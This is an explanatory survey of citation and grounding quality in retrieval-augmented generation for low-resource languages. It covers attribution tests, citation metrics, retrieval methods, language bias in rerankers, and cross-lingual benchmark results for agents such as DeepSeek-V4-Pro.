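# Citation and grounding quality in retrieval-augmented generation for low-resource languages

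## What it means for an answer to be grounded and cited across languages

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The system fetches passages from a collection of documents and gives them to the model with the question. The model then writes its answer from those passages instead of relying only on what it learned in training. Many RAG systems also attach citations so that readers can check a sentence against its source.

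English dominates the document collections and training text that these systems draw on. A low-resource language has little digital text, annotated data or tool support compared with English. Yoruba, Wolof and Zulu are common examples. Its speakers may want to ask questions in it, and other people may need documents that exist only in that language. In either case, a system can miss the right passage, misread it, add claims that the passage does not contain, or cite the wrong source.

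### How a RAG system produces a cited answer

In *Quality-Aware Translation Tagging in Multilingual RAG system*, Moon, Kim and Verma (2025) run a fairly typical pipeline on Korean, Finnish and Chinese questions. The question goes first to a retriever, a program that picks candidate passages out of an index of millions. Lexical retrievers such as BM25 score a passage by the words it shares with the question. Dense retrievers, the kind used here, convert question and passage into lists of numbers and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An English question and a Zulu document share few words apart from names, but a multilingual dense retriever can in principle give the two similar numbers.

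A reranker then compares each candidate with the question more closely and keeps the best five. A machine translation model translates any passages in a foreign language, and a language model grades each translation for meaning, grammar and fluency. Many systems skip translation and grading and use the foreign passages as they are. The system then adds the passages to the prompt, which is the text the model receives, and the model writes the answer.

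In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) present ALCE, a benchmark for systems that cite sources. They split their document collections into 100-word passages, number the top few in the prompt, and instruct the model to put the numbers of the supporting passages after each statement. Other systems write the answer first and then look for a matching source.

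Newer deep research agents repeat retrieval many times. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), an agent writes a search query, reads the opening of five documents, and decides whether to search again. GPT-5 averaged about 22 searches per question with the best retriever in the study. Repeated searching lets an agent recover from a bad first search, but the agent can also follow a wrong lead for twenty searches.

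### Truth, grounding and correct citation

Suppose a rice farmer asks what causes blast, a disease of the crop, and the system answers that a fungus does. The answer is true. It is also grounded if the passages in the prompt support it, and correctly cited if the passage it cites supports it.

An answer can easily have some of these properties without the others. A model that learned the fact in training can state it even when every retrieved passage is about fertiliser, and the answer is then true but ungrounded. If a manual wrongly lists an insect as the cause, and the model repeats this and cites the manual, the answer is grounded and correctly cited but false. A model can also take the fact from one manual and cite another.

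*Evaluating and Modeling Attribution for Cross-Lingual Question Answering* (Muller, Wieting and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that answers can be true but ungrounded. For the study, hired speakers of five languages checked the sources of CORA, a system that answers questions from Wikipedia passages in any language. Among answers that exactly matched the reference answer, the raters found no supporting passage for 7% in Telugu, 20% in Finnish, about a third in Bengali and Russian, and 47% in Japanese. A test that counted only right answers would have scored all of these as successes. The shares do not simply follow resource level, since Japanese has far more text online than Telugu. The exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems because CORA uses small, old models and its answers are only a few words long.

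Gao and colleagues deliberately produced the same split between correctness and citation quality in English. They had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the closest-matching passage to each sentence. On ASQA, one of their three datasets, these answers were nearly as correct as those written from retrieved passages (38.3 against 40.4 on their scale), but the citations supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% for answers written from retrieved passages. On ELI5, another of the datasets, the answers from memory were more correct, but their citations were again much worse.

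Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, add a stricter condition, citation faithfulness: the cited passage must also have helped to cause the statement. A model may state from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model did not use the source. To look for such cases, they took short phrases that Command R+, a model trained for RAG, had cited in English answers, pasted them without context into other documents, and asked again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited. The test is indirect, since the added text may itself change how the model works, and it covers only one model. The usual measures of citation quality are not designed to capture faithfulness.

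Translation adds a complication because a passage may then exist in two versions. Moon and colleagues examined an earlier method that translates retrieved passages and has a language model rewrite them. For a Korean question about when Gwisil Boksin, a seventh-century general, died, the retriever returned a passage on the novelist Rumer Godden, who died on 8 November 1998. The rewriting step turned this into a statement that Boksin died on that day, and the final answer repeated it. The answer was grounded in the text the model received but not in the document a reader would open. Moon and colleagues checked 1,855 passages by hand and found 214 in which the rewriting had inserted names, places or dates from the question that the original lacked. When a pipeline alters its passages, support therefore has to be checked against the original as well as the prompt.

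### The "according to" test

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned the loose idea of support into a test that human raters can apply, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A sentence *s*, read in its context, is attributable to a set *P* of source passages supplied by the system if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to *P*, *s*".

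Raters see the context because sentences in an answer depend on earlier ones. In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system replies that he was 25 years old. Nobody can check that reply without knowing who "he" is and which moment the reply refers to. Raters therefore judge the explicature, linguists' term for a paraphrase that keeps the meaning and can be understood by itself. Here it is "George Harrison was 25 when 'Wonderwall Music' came out." A passage that gives his birth date (25 February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) supports this, although the rater has to do the subtraction.

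For a sentence to pass, four things must hold:

- the system supplies *P* along with the sentence;
- the sentence makes sense in its context;
- its explicature is a standalone proposition, meaning a declarative sentence that a reader can interpret once the time is fixed;
- the explicature passes the "according to" test.

Raters judge an answer in two stages. They first see the answer without its source and say whether they can understand all of it. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source here, since raters who can see it may use it to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. Raters then read the source and say whether it supports *all* of the information in the answer. A sentence fails if it is only mostly supported or if it changes a slight detail. The standard deliberately leaves aside whether the source is true or reliable, so an answer supported by the farmer's faulty manual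 would pass.

In a multilingual evaluation, the generic hearer that AIS assumes must have a particular language and background. Muller and colleagues had examples judged twice, once by raters who read everything in the language of the question and once by raters who read everything in English, with machine translation where needed. The verdicts differed on between 4.1% (Telugu) and 10.5% (Finnish) of examples. A manual review found no disagreements caused by translation errors. Some disagreements seem to come from differences in background knowledge. For example, English-speaking raters accepted a passage saying that the United States has 50 states as support for the answer "50" to a question about how many *countries* it contains, but Telugu-speaking raters did not. A small difference in AIS scores between two languages may therefore reflect the raters rather than the system.

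### Citation recall and citation precision

Human rating is slow and expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another. Let φ(*p*, *s*) = 1 when the model classifies passage *p* as supporting sentence *s*, and 0 otherwise. They use φ to define two scores.

An answer's **citation recall** is the average score of its sentences. A sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together, and 0 otherwise.

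**Citation precision** belongs to individual citations. A citation *c* attached to sentence *s* is "irrelevant" if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not support the sentence alone;
- φ(the sentence's other cited passages, *s*) = 1, so the sentence keeps its support without *c*.

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. An answer's precision is the average score of its citations.

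A hypothetical answer to the farmer shows how the rules work. The model has three passages. Passage A says that a fungus causes blast and attacks the leaves and panicles (the grain-bearing heads). Passage B is about drying and storing grain. Passage C says that heavy use of nitrogen fertiliser makes blast worse. The answer has four sentences and five citations.

| Sentence in the answer | Cites | Sentence recall | Citation precision |
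| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fungus causes rice blast. | A | 1 | A: 1 |
| Blast attacks the leaves and the panicles. | A, B | 1 | A: 1; B: 0 |
| Heavy nitrogen fertiliser makes blast worse. | C | 1 | C: 1 |
| Farmers should burn infected straw. | B | 0 | B: 0 |

Recall is 3/4 and precision is 3/5. Passage B scores 0 as a citation for the sentence on leaves and panicles because it adds nothing to Passage A. It also scores 0 as a citation for the advice on straw because that sentence has no support. The advice may be sound, but the score measures only whether the cited passage contains it. If another passage had fully described the symptoms, the answer could have cited it alongside A without penalty. Gao and colleagues deliberately allow redundant sources because human writers also cite several for an important claim.

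An answer can have high citation recall and precision without being a good answer. A system that copies the top passage and cites it gets almost perfect scores on both, which is why ALCE scores correctness and fluency separately. Errors by the entailment model also make the citation scores less accurate. On English answers, the model agreed with human raters on 85.1% of recall decisions and 77.6% of precision decisions.

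Citation recall and precision can be defined differently in different papers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines them for human raters, who may judge that a citation gives partial support. Its example sentence says that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one source supports each half, both citations count under either that paper's definition or ALCE's. If a third source repeats the point about cardiovascular health, all three citations count under Liu and colleagues' definition, because together they support the sentence and none does so alone. Under ALCE's rule, both cardiovascular sources are irrelevant because the sentence is still supported when either one is removed, so only the cholesterol source counts. The sentence's citation precision is therefore 3/3 under Liu and colleagues' definition and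 1/3 under ALCE's.

*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also reports citation precision and recall, for research agents that work from a fixed collection with known evidence documents. Its figures can be compared across its own conditions but should not be compared with ALCE's.

### What makes a language "low-resource"

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much text a system can use. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) opens by comparing two official languages with about 29 million and 18 million native speakers. The first had 2 million Wikipedia articles and the second had 5,500. The paper then sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, which it uses as a stand-in for unlabelled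 text.

| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | virtually none | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 |
| 1 | some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | Cherokee, Bhojpuri | 222 |
| 2 | a small set of labelled data | Zulu, Swahili, Amharic | 19 |
| 3 | strong web presence, too little labelled data | Bengali, Indonesian | 28 |
| 4 | much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | Korean, Russian | 18 |
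| 5 | plenty of both | English, Japanese, Spanish | 7 |

The classes date from 2020 and some languages have surely moved since, but they are still useful as a common scale. Few papers apply such a scale consistently. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers that use the term and found little agreement on its meaning. Most papers point to a lack of data, which can mean labelled examples, raw text, or benchmarks to test on. Others point to a lack of software tools, trained linguists, or speakers. Languages with similar amounts of data can differ greatly in other ways. Cherokee and Kalaallisut (Greenlandic) are both in class 1, but Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, while Kalaallisut has about 50,000 and is the official language of Greenland.

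Papers disagree about whether Korean is a low-resource language. Moon and colleagues call both Korean and Finnish low-resource, which is understandable relative to English, since their Wikipedia index holds 1.6 million Korean and 1.5 million Finnish entries against 25 million English ones. Lu and colleagues put Korean in their high-resource group with French and German, and reserve "low-resource" for Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. One paper's low-resource average can therefore include a language that another paper counts as high-resource, so it is safer to compare results language by language. Resource level is also hard to separate from script and from how models split words into pieces. For example, CORA's generator took in about ten passages per question in Japanese but only five in Bengali.

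### Who asks in which language

A test has to specify the language of the question, the documents and the answer. The answer is normally in the same language as the question, which leaves four main arrangements.

In the first case, the question, the sources and the answer are all in the user's language. For example, a Telugu speaker asks in Telugu about local news, government or history, and the system answers from Telugu pages that the speaker can open and read. According to *MIMO* (2026), a paper on multilingual retrieval, recent retrieval benchmarks concentrate on this case, testing each language separately with questions and documents in that language.

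*Cost-Efficient Cross-Lingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Low-Resource Languages* (Hossain, Subhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for farmers in Bangladesh who ask questions in Bengali, while the authoritative rice manuals are in English. The system translates the question into English and adds scientific terms for local words ("Magra" becomes "stem borer"). It then retrieves from about 180 pages of manuals, writes an answer in English and translates it into Bengali. The paper shows results for only three example queries, so it is more useful for understanding the users' situation than for measuring how well the system works. A farmer who reads only Bengali cannot check a citation to an English manual, even when the citation is correct, and none of the scores above measure this problem.

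A journalist or an aid worker who works in English might need to ask what local records in a low-resource language say. Lu and colleagues test this case with 830 difficult English questions from BrowseComp-Plus. They had GPT-5.4 translate the evidence documents so that all the evidence for each question is in one of twelve languages, including English, which was left untranslated as the reference. Expert annotators gave the translations mean scores above 4 out of 5 in every language. This design isolates the effect of language because the facts stay the same. However, the documents in Wolof or Zulu are translated English web pages and keep the subjects and structure of the originals. Pages that Wolof speakers write for each other may be easier or harder to find and read.

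A search of the open web draws on documents in several languages at once, and *MIMO* calls this the most realistic setting for global web search. Lu and colleagues reproduce it with 420 evidence documents in each of the twelve languages, though the questions stay in English. In this setting, a system also has to choose between languages. If a Swahili page and an English page state the same fact, it may consistently retrieve or cite the English one, even when the Swahili page would serve the reader better.

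Results for one arrangement of languages may not hold for another. An agent that reads Yoruba documents well enough to answer in English may not be able to write a supported answer in Yoruba. Even within one arrangement, a bad citation score can have several causes, which cannot be distinguished from the score alone. The retriever may have missed the document, the model may have misread it, added claims it does not support, or attached the wrong citation to a correct fact, or the entailment model may have failed to recognise good support.

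Evidence recall and oracle settings help separate these causes. Evidence recall is the share of the needed documents that the system retrieved. An oracle setting gives the model all the needed documents, so any remaining errors must arise after retrieval. Researchers can use both to find the step at which quality falls when a low-resource language is involved, and for which combinations of question and document languages.

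## Finding the evidence: retrieval from sources in low-resource languages

### What there is to find

A retriever can return only text that exists, and many languages have little of it. When Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024) audited every non-English edition of Wikipedia in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, the Cree edition had 187 documents and the Cherokee edition had 1,113. They applied filters that engineers normally use on messy web text, removing characters from scripts that the language does not use, then exact duplicate articles, then near-duplicates. Removing near-duplicates alone eliminated 28% of all non-English articles.

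Article counts can be misleading. The Yoruba edition had 33,819 documents, but almost 60% were exact duplicates, many of which contained only the Yoruba word for "Reference". Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, had 6.1 million documents, more than twice as many as Swedish. Bots generated most of the Cebuano documents, and 80% were removed as near-duplicates.

Some small editions score well. The best of the audit's four quality tiers includes 113 languages from the two lowest classes of Joshi and colleagues' resource scale, probably because dedicated volunteers maintain those editions. But the filters catch only repetition and foreign script. They would miss a mistranslated article in the right alphabet, which may be a more serious problem than either for a system that cites its sources.

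Machine translation is common in some of these editions. *Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) examined 106 Swahili articles and flagged 44 (41.5%) as the work of bots or Wikipedia's translation tool, compared with 13.3% of the 889 articles checked across all languages. The check relied on edit tags and usernames, so it would miss text pasted in from another translator. MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) reports volunteers' estimates that between 40% and 60% of articles in four African-language editions are uncorrected machine translations. The magazine also estimated that more than two-thirds of the longer pages in Inuktitut, an Indigenous language of Canada, had machine-translated portions.

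Translation can damage an article's references as well as its prose. According to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* (2026), editors found AI-translated articles with swapped sources, new sentences with no source, and paragraphs based on unrelated material. A RAG system can cite such a page correctly even though the page's own reference may not support the answer.

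A system that searches only in English will miss sources. Taylor (2026), in *Cross-language differences in scholarly citation across 36 multilingual Wikipedias*, counted 2.3 million research publications that non-English editions cite but the English edition does not. Larger editions tended to have a higher share of unique references, so most of this material is probably not in the smallest languages.

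### Matching words

If the right document exists, the retriever still has to connect it with the question. BM25, the standard method of keyword search, gives document *d* a score for question *q* by adding up a contribution from each question word *t*:

score(*q*, *d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *d*) / [*f*(*t*, *d*) + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / *L*)]

Here *f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times the word occurs in the document, IDF(*t*) gives rare words more weight, and |*d*| / *L* is the document's length divided by the average length. The constants *k*₁ and *b*, often 1.2 and 0.75, limit the advantage a document gains from repeating a word or being long. A word that does not occur in the document adds zero to the score.

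Suppose someone asks in English, "What causes rice blast?", and the collection contains the Swahili sentence *Kuvu husababisha ugonjwa huu wa mpunga* ("A fungus causes this disease of rice"). The two have no words in common, so the sentence's BM25 score is zero. BM25 could find the document only through a term written the same way in both languages, such as a number, a person's name or the Latin name of the fungus.

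Names help only if the two languages share a script. In tests by Lu and colleagues, an agent given English questions and searching with BM25 retrieved 25% of the needed documents in Yoruba and 17% in Zulu, but only 3% in Chinese and less than 1% in Korean. Yoruba and Zulu use the Latin alphabet, so many names probably kept a form that BM25 could match after translation. This was one of the few advantages the low-resource languages had in that study.

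*MLAIRE* (Jang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem on a much wider set of languages. It pooled 488 passages, each in 122 language variants, and searched the pool with questions in every language. More than half of the variants count as low-resource on the paper's own scale. The score, nDCG, reaches 100 if all the versions of the right passage rank first. BM25 scored 7.3, and the best dense retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, scored 74.4. BM25 found the version in the question's own language among its top 200 results for 93% of questions, but it scored low because it missed most of the other 121 versions.

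### Matching meaning

A dense retriever avoids the vocabulary problem by comparing vectors, the lists of numbers into which it converts the texts. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector **q** and the passage's vector **d**:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| |**d**|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Developers train the retriever on questions paired with passages that answer them, so that true pairs score higher than mismatched ones. If the training data also connects languages, for example through translated sentences, an English question and a Swahili passage about the same fungus should have similar vectors.

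How well cross-lingual retrieval works depends on the training text. When a language has few documents, the retriever has few chances to learn how that language's words correspond to English ones. A model of fixed size also has limited capacity to share among languages. *Bridging Language Gaps* (2025), a survey of cross-lingual retrieval, describes a "curse of multilinguality," in which adding languages to the training data improves performance up to a point, then worsens it both within and across languages.

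Dense retrieval is the better choice when the query and the sources are in different languages. *What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek and Özyiğit, 2025) reports that dense retrievers trained for cross-lingual search consistently beat keyword matching on three datasets. The advantage was largest for low-resource languages and for pairs of languages with different scripts. This narrowed the gap between high- and low-resource languages, but high-resource languages still had the best results overall.

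Some of the weakness appears even when the question and the documents are in the same language. Alemneh and Mekonnen (2026), in *The Multilingual Curse at the Retrieval Layer*, searched Amharic passages with Amharic questions. The best multilingual retriever without extra Amharic training scored 23% below the best Amharic-only retriever on a measure that rewards placing the first correct passage near the top. *AfrIFact* (2026), a fact-checking benchmark, also tested questions and documents in the same language, and found a substantial gap between English and the average of ten African languages for every embedding model. The gap remained when documents in all the languages were combined in one collection, and the models performed poorly when there was a lot of irrelevant material. A multilingual model's average score across languages is therefore weak evidence that it works in any particular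 one.

It is also hard to choose a retriever for these languages from published benchmarks. *MargEmbed-Akan* (2026) gives the example of Twi, one of the most widely spoken languages in Ghana. Much of the news, health and government information that Twi speakers need is in English, so the retriever has to match a Twi question to an English passage. But the benchmarks practitioners consult under-represent African languages, and many of the existing tasks reuse material from translation tests.

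### A preference for some languages over others

A retriever may find the right content in several languages and still rank one language above the rest. Jang and colleagues tested this by checking which language version of the correct passage scored highest. Across 12 languages, multilingual-e5-large ranked the version in the question's language first 99.9% of the time, compared with 76% for Qwen3-Embedding-8B. For English questions, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the English version first only 53% of the time, so not all dense retrievers strongly prefer English.

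The training pairs may explain the difference. Multilingual-e5 was trained on questions paired with passages in the same language, whereas Qwen3-Embedding was also trained on cross-lingual pairs. Jang and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because the two model families differ in many other ways.

Further evidence of a preference for English comes from rerankers, which choose the few passages that the language model will read. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, April 2026) used about 2,700 factual questions, each in 13 languages. A retriever fetched 50 passages per question from the Wikipedias of all 13 languages, and a reranker reduced these to five. With one widely used reranker, passages in English or in the question's language made up most of the final five. The paper gives their share as around 60% in one place and more than 70% in another.

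This alone does not prove that the reranker chose poorly, because English Wikipedia is the largest and may often have the best passage. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated how much better choices could improve the answers. They sorted the 50 passages by language, had the reranker choose up to five in each language, and had the language model write a separate answer from each set. They then kept the answer that contained the largest share of the reference answer's three-letter sequences. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 48.9 to 63.6. Scores for Arabic questions rose the most, from 32.7 to 53.6, and even those for English questions rose from 70.1 to 79.3. The passages behind the best answers came from a wider mix of languages than the reranker's own choices.

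The gain of nearly 15 points probably overstates the effect of language bias, because choosing the best of several answers by comparing them with the reference answer would raise the score even if the reranker favored no language. Retraining the rerankers on passages that had led to good answers recovered only one to two points.

The paper's main example also fits the explanation imperfectly. For a question about who played the blue singer in the film *The Fifth Element*, the reranker's five passages were in Spanish, English, Italian, Russian and Chinese, and none named the actress. A German passage that named her was in tenth place. The reranker clearly ranked the useful passage too low, but only one of its five passages was in English.

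None of the 13 languages is low-resource by most definitions. Rerankers probably handle Yoruba worse than Arabic or Thai, but this study does not show how much worse.

### XBCP: the same evidence in twelve languages

The studies so far mostly test one search at a time. Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus (XBCP), the benchmark of translated evidence that Lu and colleagues released in June 2026, tests agents that search repeatedly. It asks the same 830 English questions in three settings:

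- **Original:** all the evidence is in English.
- **Cross-lingual:** each question has a single evidence language, with 69 or 70 questions per language.
- **Multilingual:** each of the 5,040 evidence documents is in a randomly assigned language, so a single question may need documents in several.

Most of the collection's roughly 100,000 documents are pages other than the evidence, and these stay in English. Many of them resemble the evidence without containing it, so a Zulu document has to compete with English documents on similar topics. Retrievers face much the same difficulty on the open web, but this mix of languages means that XBCP measures a retriever's preference for English as well as its ability to understand Zulu. The same document might be easier to find in a collection written entirely in Zulu.

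Lu and colleagues tested four agents with downloadable weights: GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The first three ran with BM25 and four dense retrievers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro with BM25 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The table shows the results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, in per cent. Evidence recall counts every document the agent retrieved in any search.

| Agent | Accuracy: original | Multilingual | Cross-lingual | Evidence recall: original | Multilingual | Cross-lingual |
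| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 32.9 | 12.0 | 11.9 | 42.9 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 38.1 | 14.6 | 15.2 | 48.2 | 29.9 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 38.6 | 18.2 | 18.0 | 43.1 | 28.1 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 72.8 | 59.8 | 53.8 |

In the cross-lingual setting, the three weaker agents lost more than half of their correct answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost about a third. Stronger agents may well lose less, but one study of four models is weak evidence for a trend.

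Evidence recall depended heavily on the retriever. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, BM25's recall fell from 24% in the original setting to 6% in the cross-lingual one. Qwen3-Embedding-4B fell from 37% to 24%, and Arctic-Embed-L-2.0 from 37% to 21%. Multilingual-e5-large did as badly as BM25, falling from 24% to 5%, although it is a dense model built for many languages. Its near-total preference for the question's language in Jang and colleagues' test would explain this, because it would rank the English distractors first for an English question.

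Searching more did not solve the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Pro went from about 29 searches per question in the original setting to 35 in the cross-lingual one and still answered fewer questions. With cross-lingual evidence, GPT-OSS-20B got 15.2% of questions right at its highest reasoning effort, making about 29 searches per question. It got the same score with English evidence at its lowest effort, making about two. Adding the agent's reasoning to each search query recovered about three points of evidence recall. The agents also became more overconfident. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 12 to 19 points.

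### Where the low-resource loss arises

All the figures above pool twelve languages, most of them high-resource. The next table separates the languages in the cross-lingual setting, again using Qwen3-Embedding-8B, with results in per cent. Lu and colleagues calculated the group averages for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, while those for DeepSeek-V4-Pro are calculated from its results for each language. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no oracle column because Lu and colleagues did not test it in the oracle setting.

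| Evidence language | Qwen3.6: evidence recall | Qwen3.6: accuracy | Qwen3.6: oracle accuracy | DeepSeek: evidence recall | DeepSeek: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English (untranslated) | 49.2 | 42.9 | 92.9 | 75.4 | 71.4 |
| Chinese | 27.9 | 15.7 | 91.4 | 56.9 | 51.4 |
| French | 35.2 | 26.1 | 97.1 | 58.6 | 50.7 |
| German | 37.0 | 27.5 | 94.2 | 70.5 | 58.0 |
| Japanese | 12.3 | 4.3 | 73.9 | 40.1 | 20.3 |
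| Korean | 17.7 | 10.1 | 85.5 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Portuguese | 29.4 | 23.2 | 95.7 | 60.5 | 56.5 |
| Spanish | 39.9 | 21.7 | 89.9 | 63.8 | 42.0 |
| **High-resource average** | **28.5** | **18.4** | **89.7** | **56.8** | **45.9** |
| Swahili | 23.7 | 17.4 | 89.9 | 51.3 | 34.8 |
| Wolof | 20.5 | 14.5 | 87.0 | 42.7 | 31.9 |
| Yoruba | 15.4 | 7.2 | 94.2 | 44.2 | 24.6 |
| Zulu | 12.4 | 4.3 | 78.3 | 34.4 | 23.2 |
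| **Low-resource average** | **18.0** | **10.9** | **87.3** | **43.1** | **28.6** |

When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had to find the evidence itself, it answered 18.4% of questions correctly in the high-resource languages and 10.9% in the low-resource ones. In the oracle setting, where it was given the documents, the figures were 89.7% and 87.3%. The gap shrank from 7.5 to 2.4 percentage points, which suggests that the model's difficulty with low-resource languages was mostly in finding the evidence rather than reading it.

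With the documents supplied, the agent answered 65 of 69 questions in German and the same number in Yoruba. When it had to search, it answered 19 with German evidence and 5 with Yoruba evidence. Its evidence recall was 37% for German and 15% for Yoruba.

Evidence recall in the low-resource group is 63% of its level in the high-resource group, while oracle accuracy is 97% of its high-resource level. As a rough calculation, if the two effects simply multiplied, accuracy in the low-resource group would be about 62% of the high-resource figure; it is actually 59%. Accuracy does not have to fall in proportion to recall, since one missing document can make a question unanswerable, but retrieval is plainly the larger factor in this agent's loss of accuracy.

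"Retrieval" here includes the agent's search decisions as well as the retriever. The agent writes the search queries and decides when to stop, so bad queries also lower evidence recall. In the set-up that XBCP uses, following Chen and colleagues, an agent sees only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each search result. That many tokens probably cover less text in Yoruba or Zulu than in English. An agent could therefore retrieve the right document without seeing the relevant passage, and evidence recall would still count this as a success.

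The conclusion also holds less well for weaker models. GPT-OSS-20B's oracle results, averaged in the same way, are 80.0% for the high-resource languages and 69.9% for the low-resource ones, a gap of 10 points, compared with about 4 points for GPT-OSS-120B. A developer who uses a small model to save money should expect some loss in reading as well as in retrieval.

Models answer less accurately when the evidence is in another language, even in the high-resource group. Across all the questions, oracle accuracy fell between the original and the cross-lingual setting by 4.7 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 9.4 for GPT-OSS-120B and 12.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. Lu and colleagues then translated the instructions and the question into the language of the evidence, so that the model no longer had to switch between languages. Accuracy fell further, from 77.6% to 71.7% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 85.3% to 79.9% for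 GPT-OSS-120B. This test is the closest that XBCP comes to a user who asks in Yoruba or Zulu, but it does not measure whether the system could have found the documents for that user.

The results for single languages are uncertain because each language has few questions. Each question is worth about 1.4 points, and the 4.3% accuracy for Zulu means three correct answers out of 69. Each language also has different questions, some of which may be harder. The group averages are more reliable. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the 7.5-point gap in accuracy between the groups is about three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2.3-point oracle gap is within one standard error of zero, so the true gap could easily be zero or several points larger than measured. Lu and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so the variation between runs is unknown.

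Translation quality could explain part of the retrieval gap. Expert annotators rated the accuracy of the Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof translations at 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for the European languages. The high oracle scores suggest that the translations kept the facts needed to answer, but awkward or unusual wording could still make a document harder to retrieve.

Nor does resource level explain everything in the table: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found only half as much of the evidence in Japanese as in Swahili.

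### What happens to the citations

XBCP also scores the agents' citations. Unlike ALCE, it compares them with the list of evidence documents that annotators identified for each question:

- **coverage** is the share of answers that cite anything;
- **citation precision** is the share of cited documents that are on the list;
- **citation recall** is the share of listed documents that the answer cites.

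The scoring does not test whether a cited document supports the sentence it is attached to. An agent gets full credit for citing a listed document even if it comes after the wrong claim, and no credit for citing an unlisted page even if that page supports the claim.

The results with Qwen3-Embedding-8B are as follows. All columns except the number of citations are in per cent.

| Agent | Setting | Coverage | Citations per answer | Citation precision | Citation recall |
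| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Original | 50.4 | 2.4 | 66.3 | 29.5 |
| | Multilingual | 31.9 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 16.7 |
| | Cross-lingual | 30.4 | 2.0 | 42.6 | 18.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Original | 60.6 | 4.1 | 50.9 | 29.0 |
| | Multilingual | 43.9 | 3.9 | 24.3 | 12.2 |
| | Cross-lingual | 42.7 | 3.8 | 26.3 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Original | 41.4 | 3.1 | 72.4 | 40.2 |
| | Multilingual | 24.8 | 2.8 | 59.6 | 31.8 |
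| | Cross-lingual | 25.7 | 2.7 | 61.1 | 31.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Original | 88.1 | 4.0 | 85.8 | 61.3 |
| | Multilingual | 79.6 | 3.6 | 79.6 | 50.1 |
| | Cross-lingual | 74.5 | 3.6 | 70.8 | 48.3 |

Coverage, precision and recall fall for every agent when the evidence is translated. With cross-lingual evidence, nearly three in ten of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's citations point to a document that is not on the list, about twice the original rate. More than half of GPT-OSS-20B's citations do the same.

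The table understates the loss because precision leaves out answers without citations. Recall seems to leave them out too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's citation recall with cross-lingual evidence (31.3%) is higher than its evidence recall over all questions (26.7%), which would make little sense if uncited answers counted as zero. Multiplying recall by coverage counts them as zero. By this measure, the share of all listed evidence that DeepSeek-V4-Pro cites falls from 54% to 36%, and GPT-OSS-20B's share falls from 15% to 6%.

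Much of this loss seems to begin in retrieval. Lu and colleagues looked at answers in which three agents cited sources but none of the listed documents. GPT-OSS-120B gave 226 such answers in the original setting (45% of its answers with citations) and 248 in the cross-lingual setting (70%). In 164 of those 248, the agent had never retrieved a listed document and cited English distractors instead. In the other 84, it had retrieved at least one but cited something else. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 68 of 90 such answers in the cross-lingual setting came from failed retrieval.

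Weaker retrieval also goes with weaker citation when everything is in English, since an agent with poor search results tends to cite them anyway. In Chen and colleagues' original benchmark, switching from Qwen3-Embedding-8B to BM25 lowered citation precision from 83.4% to 71.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.5% to 37.0% for GPT-4.1.

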